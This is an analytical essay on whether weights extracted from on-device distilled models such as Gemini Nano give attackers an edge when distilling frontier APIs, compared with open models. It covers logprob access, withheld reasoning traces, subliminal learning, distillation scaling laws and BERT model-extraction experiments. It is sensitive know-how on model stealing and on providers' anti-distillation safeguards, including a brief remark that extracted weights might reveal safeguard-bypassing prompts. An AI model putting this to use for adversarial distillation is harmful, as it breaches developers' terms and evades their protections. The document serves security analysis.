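# Extracted on-device student models as a starting point for distilling frontier APIs

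## What a shipped student is and what an attacker would do with it

Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually much larger model, the teacher. Companies that build large language models use distillation to make versions that run on a phone or laptop without a server, and some of these small models come installed on the device. Google's Gemini Nano and Apple's on-device model are the best-known examples. A *shipped student* is a distilled model whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) are stored on the user's device, although the company never offered them for download. An *extracted student* is a copy of those weights taken off the device.

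The large models stay on the companies' servers. Outsiders reach them through an API, a programming interface that accepts a prompt and charges for the text it returns. That text can serve as training data, so someone with an extracted student could keep training it on answers bought from its own teacher. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether this works better than doing the same with a small open model that anyone may download, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen, so the answer has to come from related evidence.

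### Training on probabilities and training on text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share.

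Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a teacher has learned shows up in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier looking at a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio of the two carries information about how the classifier generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not. They trained the student on the teacher's whole distribution, at a raised temperature so that the small probabilities had some weight. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. The large network made 67.

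In a variant of that test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs for other digits, such as 2s and 8s. These were small image classifiers, very different from chat models, but the result gives a reason to think that logits can transfer information the training examples do not show.

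For language models the same idea gives a loss (the quantity that training reduces) summed over every position in a text. Write $p$ for the teacher, $q_\theta$ for the student with weights $\theta$, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the text and $V$ for the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied this loss to machine translation and set beside it a version that needs only the teacher's finished output. In their recipe, a developer trains a teacher, has it translate all the source sentences in the training set, and then trains the student on those translations as though people had written them. The inner sum disappears:

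$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which means further training a model to reproduce example answers. *SODA* (2026) proposes a newer method but describes supervised fine-tuning as the dominant approach when the teacher is a closed model.

A made-up example shows what is lost with the inner sum. Suppose the prompt is "The largest city in Australia is" and only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives Sydney 0.70, Melbourne 0.25 and Canberra 0.05, while an untrained student gives each a third. Hinton and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss. At temperature 1, it moves each token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

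| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from the sampled text "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Melbourne | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

A student trained on the full probabilities learns in a single step that Melbourne is a much better wrong answer than Canberra, while one trained only on the text learns that both are equally wrong.

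An attacker can estimate the missing information by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. The teacher will write "Melbourne" a quarter of the time, and the text-based pushes will average out to the push in the full-probability column. Each sample is a noisy measurement of that push, so the attacker needs many of them. Estimating Canberra's 5% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 samples of that single token. But if the teacher always returns its most likely output, the alternatives never appear, however many queries the attacker makes. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes training on the single most likely sentence as standard distillation over whole sentences with the temperature taken to zero.

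A student distilled from a teacher's logits is not necessarily much better than one distilled from its text. Kim and Rush compared the two methods using BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. For English to German, a mid-sized student scored 17.6 with no distillation, 17.7 with the teacher's word-by-word probabilities and 19.0 with the teacher's text. For Thai to English, the two methods were nearly level, at 13.6 for probabilities and 13.4 for text. They suggest that a small student does better to use its limited capacity on the teacher's best answer than on the whole space of possible translations. The comparison is not clean, since the text-trained student also learned from different sentences (the teacher's translations instead of human ones), and for the smallest students a combination of both methods worked better than either alone.

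### What an API returns, and what the developer keeps

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call distillation white-box when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities or hidden states (the intermediate numbers computed inside the network), and black-box when it has only the teacher's text. Buyers of a frontier API have only the text because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most frontier models do not expose their logits.

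Some APIs are partial exceptions. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's Vertex AI would return the probability of each chosen token and those of its top alternatives, and Google's API reference lets the customer set how many. In the Australian example, a list of the top two would give the exact probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne and leave 5% for everything else, so it would provide most of the information in the full distribution. OpenAI seems to offer the option mainly on older models. One user of its developer forum, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, shows a working request for the top 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano. Another, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error to expect from most of the GPT-5 series, which is that reasoning models do not support the feature. Forum posts are weak evidence and these settings change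 often. Even when probabilities are available, Ye and colleagues point out that matching them becomes difficult if teacher and student cut text into different tokens. An extracted student that shares its teacher's tokeniser would avoid this problem, unlike most open models from other companies.

Reasoning traces matter more for current models. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. A student trained on the answer to a hard mathematics problem sees a number and perhaps a tidy explanation, whereas a student trained on the trace also sees the attempts, checks and corrections that led there. All three of the largest American API providers hold the trace back:

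- OpenAI returns a summary of the reasoning if the customer asks for one. For use in later turns the API passes the reasoning along only in unreadable form, and it discards those items when the customer switches to another model family or organisation, which the documentation describes as "one of our safeguards against distillation".
- Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its API documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer models return no reasoning text at all by default. A customer can opt in to a summary, which a separate model writes, and a prompt that tries to draw the reasoning out into the answer may meet a refusal.
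- Google also outputs only summaries, though like the other two it charges for the full reasoning.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to serve the full reasoning trace of the company's open, downloadable gpt-oss models, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this.

A company distilling its own model faces none of these limits. It can record the logits at every position, read the hidden states, keep the full traces, and generate as much text as its servers allow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry association of large AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of distillation by permission as well as access. *Authorised distillation* takes place inside a company or under a permissive licence, may use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, and has small on-device models among its main uses. *Adversarial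 distillation* often involves covert or indirect access, usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and uses only the teacher's outputs. An extracted student comes from authorised distillation but is held by someone who can otherwise carry out only the adversarial kind. Its weights may hold some of the information in the teacher's logits, which no API customer can buy. This is the main reason to suspect that an extracted student might be a better starting model than an open one.

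### The attacker's position

The attacker has the student's weights and a budget for API queries and computing, and wants a model that does as much as possible of what the teacher does. They can also download any small open model for free in a few minutes, without having to extract it from a device.

The work would be much the same from either starting point. Ye and colleagues carried out a representative version of it as research, using open models as students. They took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, collected GPT-5-Chat's answer to each, and fine-tuned five Qwen and Llama models on the results for three passes through the data, or roughly 2,400 training steps. They also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which they trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers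 that the discriminator classified as the teacher's. This is a form of on-policy distillation (the student writes the text and receives feedback on it) that does not need the teacher's probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists the same procedure among common adversarial methods.

Whether an extracted student is a good starting point for distillation is easily confused with two other questions: how capable it already is, and what an attacker could learn about the teacher from its weights. A shipped model may be useful to whoever copies it without further training, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to training on new teacher data. The weights might also reveal information about the teacher, for example its tokeniser, or prompts that get past the safeguards of both models. That could matter for security even if the student were a poor starting model, and it needs separate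 evidence.

### What counts as an advantage

Let $S(w, N, C)$ be the score on some fixed set of tests after an attacker trains starting model $w$ on $N$ answers from the teacher's API with an amount of computing $C$. The advantage of the extracted student is

$$A(N, C) = S(w_{\text{extracted}}, N, C) - \max_{w \,\in\, \text{open}} S(w, N, C)$$

The gap can also be measured as the number of extra queries the best open model would need to reach the score that the extracted student reached with $N$. On a graph of score against queries, $A$ is the vertical distance between the two curves and the number of queries saved is the horizontal distance. Queries saved are often the more natural measure for an attacker, because they determine how much money is saved and how much the risk of detection falls. Where the curves have flattened out, a small $A$ can mean a large saving. Half a point may correspond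 to a million queries, or to a score that the open model never reaches.

The definition uses final scores because initial leads do not reliably last. Ye and colleagues' results on held-out chat prompts illustrate this. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Starting model | Before distillation | After fine-tuning on the teacher's text | After the discriminator method |
|---|---|---|---|
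| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

At both of the smaller sizes, Qwen started 1.8 points ahead of Llama but fell slightly behind after plain fine-tuning on the same answers, so anyone who had measured only the starting scores would have predicted the wrong winner in those two comparisons. Under the discriminator method, Qwen finished ahead by less than a point. The lead from size held up better, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen starting 4.2 points above the 3-billion one and ending 3.1 above it. Differences of a few tenths may well be noise, since the test had 500 prompts and the experimenters picked the best-scoring checkpoint of each run. A chat score from another model is also a rough guide to harder abilities.

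The formula uses a $\max$ because attackers can choose which open model to start from. An extracted student that finishes two points above a Llama model has no value as a starting model if a freely available Qwen model finishes three points above the same Llama. New open models also keep coming out, so a student that shipped last year should be compared with the models available today. Unless the final model has to run on a phone, the right comparison is with the best open model that the attacker has enough compute to train, which may be several times larger than the extracted student.

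Finally, $A$ depends on $N$ and $C$, which vary by orders of magnitude between attackers. Among published projects, s1 used a thousand examples and Alpaca 52,000. The campaigns that developers have alleged against competitors are far larger. With few queries, a model's final score stays close to where it began, so the *head start*, the lead that one starting model has before any new teacher data, matters most. That lead can fade with very many queries, and then the *ceiling* matters most, meaning the performance that a starting model approaches as the data grows without limit. An attacker with that much data can probably also afford to train a much larger open model. $A$ could well be positive at a thousand queries and negative at ten million, so the two kinds of attacker need separate answers.

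## Theory: how the starting model affects what distillation yields

Three numbers roughly describe an attacker's progress from any starting model: the error before training on new teacher data, the speed at which the error falls, and the floor it approaches. A low floor in error is the same thing as a high ceiling in performance. The curve below is invented, as are all the values that go into it, but it shows how the three interact. After $n$ answers from the teacher, the error is

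$$E(n) = \text{floor} + \frac{\text{start} - \text{floor}}{1 + n/1000}$$

Suppose an extracted student starts at 0.50 and an open model at 0.60, and both have a floor of 0.30. The last column shows the same open model with a floor of 0.25.

| Teacher answers | Extracted student, floor 0.30 | Open model, floor 0.30 | Open model, floor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 500 | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
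| 2,000 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.318 | 0.327 | 0.282 |

With equal floors, the open model needs 500 answers to reach the error at which the extracted student started. If each answer takes 10,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning that the attacker pays for but cannot read, the total is 5 million tokens. API prices vary and change often, but at an assumed $10 to $50 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $50 to $250. That is probably less than the labour cost of extracting a model from a phone and making it trainable.

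By 10,000 answers the gap has shrunk to about 0.009, but the number of answers saved has grown to 5,500, because the open model would need 15,500 to match the extracted student. At the same assumed prices, those 5,500 answers would cost between $550 and $2,750. This growth in the saving depends on the shape of the curve. If the extracted student were simply 500 answers further along the open model's own curve, the saving would stay at 500 and the gap at 10,000 answers would be about 0.001. Without a direct experiment, nobody can say which shape is closer to the truth.

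A difference in floors changes the result much more. With a floor of 0.25, the open model overtakes at 2,000 answers. For this curve, the crossing point depends only on the head start and the difference between the floors:

$$n^* = 1000 \times \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.30 - 0.25} = 2000$$

The open model's error drops below 0.30 after 6,000 answers, while the extracted student's error never reaches 0.30. If the extracted student learned twice as fast (500 instead of 1,000 in its formula), the open model would still overtake it at about 3,800 answers.

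### Where a head start survives new data

An extracted student may start out better than the best open model at the tasks the attacker cares about. How much of that lead remains after distillation depends on what the new data cover.

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows exactly when the starting point stops mattering for a very simple student, a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and learns from another linear classifier. If the student has $d$ weights and the training set has at least $d$ examples, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's weights. With fewer examples, it learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in directions the examples cover (the projection of those weights onto the data).

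Gradient descent on a linear model never moves the weights in a direction that no example covers. The same reasoning therefore extends to a student that starts from other weights $w_0$. Writing $w_T$ for the teacher's weights and $P$ for the projection onto the directions covered by the data, the student finishes at

$$w_{\text{final}} = P\,w_T + (I - P)\,w_0$$

Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 2) and the training examples involve only the first weight. A student that starts at (0, 2) ends at (3, 2), matching the teacher, while one that starts at (2, 0) ends at (3, 0). The second student started closer to the teacher on the first weight, but this made no difference because training would have corrected that weight anyway. The starting model affected only the final value of the second weight, which the training examples did not involve.

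Results for linear models are only a rough guide here, because language models are not linear and fine-tuning one on a narrow set of answers can damage abilities unrelated to those answers. These results do suggest the best theoretical case for an extracted student. Its developer may have trained it on the teacher's full probabilities over a very wide range of text. A few thousand API answers cover a small part of that range, and on the rest the student keeps roughly what it learned before. But an open model also keeps what it learned from its own developer. The extracted student therefore has an advantage only if it matches the teacher more closely on text the new data don't cover, and in ways that improve its answers.

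Similarity of style gives a student a narrower head start. If its phrasing, formatting and answer length already resemble the teacher's, it begins with a lower loss on the teacher's text, so fewer of its early updates go into learning how the teacher writes. This happens only if the developer trained the student on the teacher's conversational answers and the API model still writes in much the same way.

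The advantage is unlikely to last, because every answer shows the teacher's style. By contrast, only a handful of 500 answers on mixed subjects might involve any particular mathematical method. Low loss is also a poor sign of correctness. A long proof with one wrong step differs from the correct proof in only a few tokens, so a student can have a low average loss on proofs and still get most of them wrong.

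### When a shared tokeniser helps

If the API returns only text, the attacker can split the teacher's answers into the student's tokens, so a shared tokeniser makes almost no difference. A shared tokeniser helps when the API also returns token probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "Melbourne" a probability of 0.25 as a single token, but the student builds the word from "Mel" and "bourne". The attacker cannot just assign 0.25 to "Mel", because the teacher may also have given probability to other words that begin with "Mel".

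There are partial ways round a mismatch. In experiments with small open models, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distilled between model families by computing the loss only over the tokens on which both tokenisers agreed. They also gave a teacher a preference for bears and restricted the loss to the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. The preference transferred to the student most strongly when they used the top 5 to 30 tokens. The top-20 lists that some APIs have offered might therefore contain much of the useful signal.

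One important difference from an API attack is that the teacher in that test supplied probabilities for text the student had written, whereas the API options described earlier give probabilities along the teacher's own answer. An attacker who gets useful probabilities might also find an open model from the teacher's developer that uses the same tokeniser, and the extracted student's tokeniser would then give it no advantage.

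### Weights descended from the teacher's

A student may also have an advantage if its weights share a common ancestor with the teacher's. The argument comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes this effect and proves a theorem about when imitation must pull a student towards its teacher.

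The theorem assumes the teacher and student have the same architecture and start from identical weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce its own training loss, which can be for any task. The student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step must either also reduce the teacher's training loss or be at a right angle to the teacher's step, in which case it has no first-order effect on that loss.

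Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the proof in two lines. Let $\Delta$ be the teacher's step and $J$ the Jacobian at $\theta_0$, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's step changes its outputs by approximately $J\Delta$. Since the student is still at $\theta_0$, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is also $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared gap with a step of size $\eta$, its weights move by

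$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

and the overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The teacher's step points in the direction that reduces its loss fastest, so any sufficiently small student step with a positive overlap also reduces the teacher's loss. The inputs enter only through $J$, so they can be random noise. For models that output probabilities, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) adds a matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, and the overlap still cannot be negative. Text sampled from the teacher gives the same step on average, with some noise.

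Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result for the student's predictions instead of its weights. They also find that the teacher's change can affect the student in at most as many independent directions as there are outputs for the student to match.

Now suppose the student starts from different weights and has a Jacobian $J_S$ of its own. Writing $f_T$ and $f_S$ for the outputs of teacher and student, the overlap becomes

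$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,(J_S\Delta)^\top (f_T - f_S)$$

The gap $f_T - f_S$ now includes both the effect of the teacher's latest step and every other difference between the two models, so the overlap can have either sign. If the architectures also differ, $\Delta$ and $\delta$ are lists of different lengths and the overlap is undefined. Such a student can still learn from the teacher's answers, because training on them reduces the imitation loss from any starting point. It loses only the guarantee of also picking up things that the answers do not show.

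This excludes the usual shipped student, which has fewer or narrower layers than its teacher and so cannot have had the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues point this out for two sizes of the open Pythia models. Even a student that started from its teacher's initial weights has since been trained, so it is no longer at $\theta_0$ when the attacker begins.

The theorem also gives only the direction in which the student moves, not how far. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured gradient alignment over many steps in small digit classifiers that started from the same weights. The gradient for imitating the teacher and the gradient for recognising digits had a positive overlap on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, which is nearly a right angle. That small overlap still mattered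 over a whole training run. When Kitkana and Arora removed it, the student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance.

The guarantee weakens as the teacher moves away from the shared starting point. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students improved at first as the teacher trained harder, then got worse once the teacher's weights had moved too far. The Jacobian changes as the weights move, and many different weight changes can produce the same outputs. A frontier model is probably well outside the range where the proof applies after extensive further training.

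Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point for this kind of transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that they must, because a teacher's trait affects its choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and training on those numbers can pass on the trait only if the student has the same connections. Tang and colleagues later found statistically significant transfer between models that shared neither initial weights nor the order of their training data, so a shared starting point does not seem to be strictly necessary.

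The effect is still larger between closely related models, at least when the student learns from text. Among runs in which a Pythia student beat every control, the probability of the teacher's favourite animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same base model, and by 0.8 points when they differed in initial weights and data order. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Both results concern small models with a planted preference, which is very different from an ability such as writing working code.

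It is also unclear how far the effect extends to full fine-tuning of larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning transferred no preference in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that the effect emerged most readily with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer from full fine-tuning, but in a model with 160 million parameters.

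### Students made from the teacher's own weights

The ancestry argument is much stronger when a developer builds the student out of the teacher, because the two then share weights. One method is pruning, which means removing layers or other parts from a trained model and retraining what remains. Another is to train a large model so that a subset of its weights also works as a smaller model.

Suppose a company makes such a student and later updates the large model. The proof still holds approximately if the student's outputs were close to the large model's before the update, if the shared weights affect both models' outputs in much the same way, and if the update worked mainly through those weights. Training the student on the updated model's answers would then tend to reproduce the relevant part of the update, including some of what the answers did not show.

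Pruning makes these conditions hard to meet. Swift and Psounis (*KDFP*, 2026) made students by removing layers from the teacher, expecting them to be highly compatible with it. The students performed so poorly on the available training budget that the main comparisons used separately pretrained models instead. Earlier projects had repaired the damage from pruning with full pretraining, which brings the student's outputs back towards the teacher's but also moves the shared weights away from their original values.

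Nesting avoids this problem because the small model works as soon as training ends. Nesting would help an attacker only if the API served the large model that the student was nested in, or a close descendant of it. A company might well nest a phone model inside a somewhat larger phone model and serve an unrelated model through its API.

Starting close to the teacher may still speed up learning when the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) reports that training reduced the distillation loss less efficiently for image networks that started far from their teacher, which had random, untrained weights. An extracted student with a real family connection to the API model might learn faster than an open one, which would change the speed in the invented curve but would not lower the floor.

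### The ceiling of a small model

How low the error can go depends heavily on size. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy, its average loss per token on ordinary text:

$$L_S = L_T + H \times R$$

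The two factors in the product are

$$R = \left[A\,N_S^{-\alpha'} + B\,D_S^{-\beta'}\right]^{\gamma'}, \qquad H = L_T^{-c_0}\left[1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\widetilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens used to distil it. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other symbols in $H$ and $R$ are positive constants fitted to the training runs. The formula matched the observed losses to within about 1%.

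The factor $R$ describes the student's limits. More distillation data shrinks the term containing $D_S$ towards zero but doesn't change the term containing $N_S$. Even with unlimited data, a student of fixed size therefore falls short of its teacher by an amount that depends on its number of parameters. An attacker can reduce that shortfall by choosing a larger open model, whereas the size of an extracted student was determined by what fits on a phone or laptop.

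The factor $H$ describes how hard the teacher is to imitate. A better teacher has a lower cross-entropy $L_T$, which reduces the first term of the formula but increases $H$. Past a certain point the increase in $H$ outweighs the reduction in the first term, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This is called the capacity gap. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on $L_T$.

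Larger students can make use of stronger teachers. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the best teacher's loss fell as a power law as the student grew. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of its student, a simpler rule that Busbridge and colleagues treat as a special case. Under that rule, a 3-billion-parameter student would learn best from a 7.5-billion-parameter teacher, which is presumably far smaller than a frontier model.

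Frontier models can still teach small ones, and the small Qwen and Llama models that Ye and colleagues trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers improved. The students in the capacity-gap experiments learned from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities over ordinary text, whereas API attackers fine-tune a trained model on the text of chosen answers. The capacity gap does suggest that a small student may fail to learn part of what a very strong teacher offers. But this also applies to open models of the same size, so it is little help in choosing between an extracted student and a small Llama or Qwen.

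In the same experiments, Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary training at modest token budgets, but that ordinary training always did better with enough data. For a student of fixed size, the best performance distillation could reach with unlimited data was consistent with the best from ordinary training. If this holds for shipped models, learning from a frontier teacher's logits gives a student a better starting point without raising the best performance it can reach, and an open model of the same size that has trained for long enough could do just as well. None of these students had any earlier training, so the formula has no term for starting weights, and applying it to fine-tuning is an inference.

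### The old teacher and the new one

If the API still serves the model the extracted student was distilled from, further distillation may add little. In the earlier example of the prompt about the largest city in Australia, a well-distilled student already gives Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. When the teacher writes "Sydney", training pushes the student's three logits by +0.30, −0.25 and −0.05. When it writes another city, training raises that city's logit and lowers Sydney's. These pushes average to zero over many samples, so the attacker pays for samples that don't improve the student on this prompt.

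Further distillation can improve the student only on prompts where it does not yet match its teacher. Sometimes the student is too small to match it, and training on more of the teacher's answers will not help much. In other cases the developer's distillation did not cover the task, perhaps because the developer did not expect an on-device model to write long programs. The attacker can gain a lot on these tasks, but the student's earlier distillation has prepared it least for them.

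An experiment by Swift and Psounis shows how quickly returns can diminish. They took Pythia 1.4B, an open model that had already finished its normal training, and trained it on another 100 million tokens with the output probabilities of the 2.8-billion-parameter version as an extra target. Its average score on nine benchmarks went from 42.4% to 42.3%. Their own method also trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations and raised the score to 43.6%, but API customers never see those activations. A frontier model's answers to well-chosen questions should do better, since the teacher here was only twice the student's size and the training text was general.

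Often the API will have switched to a newer model. This gives the extracted student more to learn, but its resemblance to the old teacher may now help less. If the student reproduces the old teacher's probabilities, the average push on each token is the new teacher's probability minus the old one's. The extracted student has an advantage only where the old teacher is closer to the new one than the best open model is.

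That could happen often with tone and formatting, since a company may keep its house style and reuse much of its training data. It is less likely where the new model improves by correcting its predecessor's mistakes. Suppose the old teacher gave a wrong answer with 80% confidence and the new one gives the right answer. A student that copied the old teacher has to unlearn the mistake, while an open model that was unsure starts closer to the target. Busbridge and colleagues also found that the divergence between student and teacher grew with the teacher's ability in every case they tested, so a stronger replacement is likely to be harder to match from either starting point.

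Any relation between the student's weights and the new model's depends on how the company made the new model. If the company trained it from scratch, the two sets of weights have no common origin, even if the student was pruned from the old teacher or nested inside it. If the company continued training the old model, some relation remains, but it is weaker the further the weights have moved. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these happened. An attacker could query the old model instead, for as long as the company keeps it available, but would be paying for answers from a teacher that the student has already learned from.

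## Controlled experiments that vary the starting model

There are theoretical reasons both to expect an advantage for the extracted student and to doubt it, but they are of little use for estimating the size of the effects in either direction. Experiments that train different starting models on the same teacher provide some rough measurements.

### Copying BERT through its outputs

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest published test to the choice an API attacker faces. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. After fine-tuning, it can classify a sentence or mark the answer to a question in a passage, but it doesn't write text. Krishna and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes BERT for one such task and sells access to it. An attacker sends queries, collects the outputs and fine-tunes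 another model on them. The researchers call this model extraction, although the attacker copies only the model's behaviour, not its weights.

The attacker had none of the company's training data and instead made up queries from Wikipedia text. For SQuAD, a question-answering test, the attacker took a paragraph, strung together random words from it, put a word such as "what" at the front and added a question mark. The resulting questions were mostly nonsense. For MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first with random ones. The attack used about 88,000 queries for SQuAD (an estimated $115) and 393,000 for MNLI (an estimated $388).

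BERT has a base size with 12 layers and a large size with 24. Krishna and colleagues tried each size as teacher and as starting model. The SQuAD score, F1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Teacher | Starting model | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
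| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |

An attacker can choose the starting model but not the teacher. With a BERT-base teacher, starting from BERT-large scored 0.6 points higher on MNLI and 1.2 points higher on SQuAD than starting from BERT-base, even though BERT-base matched the teacher. With a BERT-large teacher, BERT-large was both the larger starting model and the one that matched, and it scored about 5 points higher than BERT-base on each task.

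Matching the teacher to the starting model helped when the starting model stayed the same. BERT-base scored 3.2 points higher on MNLI and 1.8 points higher on SQuAD with a BERT-base teacher than with a BERT-large one, although BERT-large is usually more accurate. Averaged over the table, matched pairs scored about 2 points above mismatched pairs, and large starting models scored about 3 points above base ones. Krishna and colleagues call matching "a secondary concern", which is reasonable for an attacker who can choose a bigger model, but a 2-point effect is not negligible.

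This design can't separate two possible explanations for the matching effect. The teacher and student in a matched pair both start from the same published BERT weights, and the effect could come from those shared weights. It could also come from the capacity gap between teacher and student, since a 12-layer student may imitate a 12-layer teacher more easily whatever weights the two started from. If the shared weights are the reason, we can conclude little about phone models from this result, because a shipped student rarely has the same initial weights as a frontier teacher.

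Krishna and colleagues also tried starting from XLNet-large, a model about the same size as BERT-large that had done better on many language tasks. With a BERT-large teacher on SQuAD, the XLNet student reached 89.2 F1 and the BERT-large student reached 86.1. XLNet's lead was 3.1 points here and 2.2 points when both models trained on the original human-written data, so the mismatch with the teacher did not visibly hurt it.

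BERT-large needed between 438,000 and 876,000 queries to match the F1 score that XLNet reached with 88,000. It scored 88.4 with the smaller number and 89.4 with the larger. Starting from XLNet, a better model with no special relation to the teacher, therefore saved the attacker at least 350,000 queries, or about $460 at the estimated price.

The last comparison used QANet, a small network with no language pretraining. QANet could learn the task, scoring 79.5 F1 when trained on real SQuAD passages and questions with the teacher's answers. Switching to the Wikipedia queries lowered its score by 20.6 points, to 58.9, but lowered BERT-large's by only 4.5. This fits the theoretical argument that a starting model matters most where the new data leave gaps, since pretraining had already exposed BERT to sensible questions, while QANet was trained only on nonsensical ones. But QANet is a tiny fraction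 of BERT's size, so not all of the difference comes from pretraining.

### A second test of matching

*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) kept the starting model fixed at BERT-base and changed the teacher. Each teacher had learned to predict the star ratings of reviews on Trustpilot, a consumer review site. The attacker sent about 11,000 Amazon reviews as queries and fine-tuned BERT-base on the predictions. The researchers then trained a small network to infer the gender and age of Trustpilot reviewers from the student's internal activations.

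| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy at inferring gender and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.53% | 85.15% | 64.03% |
| BERT-large | 86.82% | 85.36% | 63.35% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.20% | 85.72% | 62.67% |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.66% | 85.40% | 62.48% |
| XLNet-large | 87.21% | 85.99% | 62.32% |
| XLNet-base | 86.91% | 86.13% | 61.91% |

The matching teacher produced the least accurate student, but it was also the least accurate teacher, so this isn't evidence that matching does harm. All six students scored within a point of one another on a test set of 2,767 reviews, where the standard error of a single score is about 0.7 points. The matching effect that Krishna and colleagues measured does not appear here, though this task may be too easy to show it.

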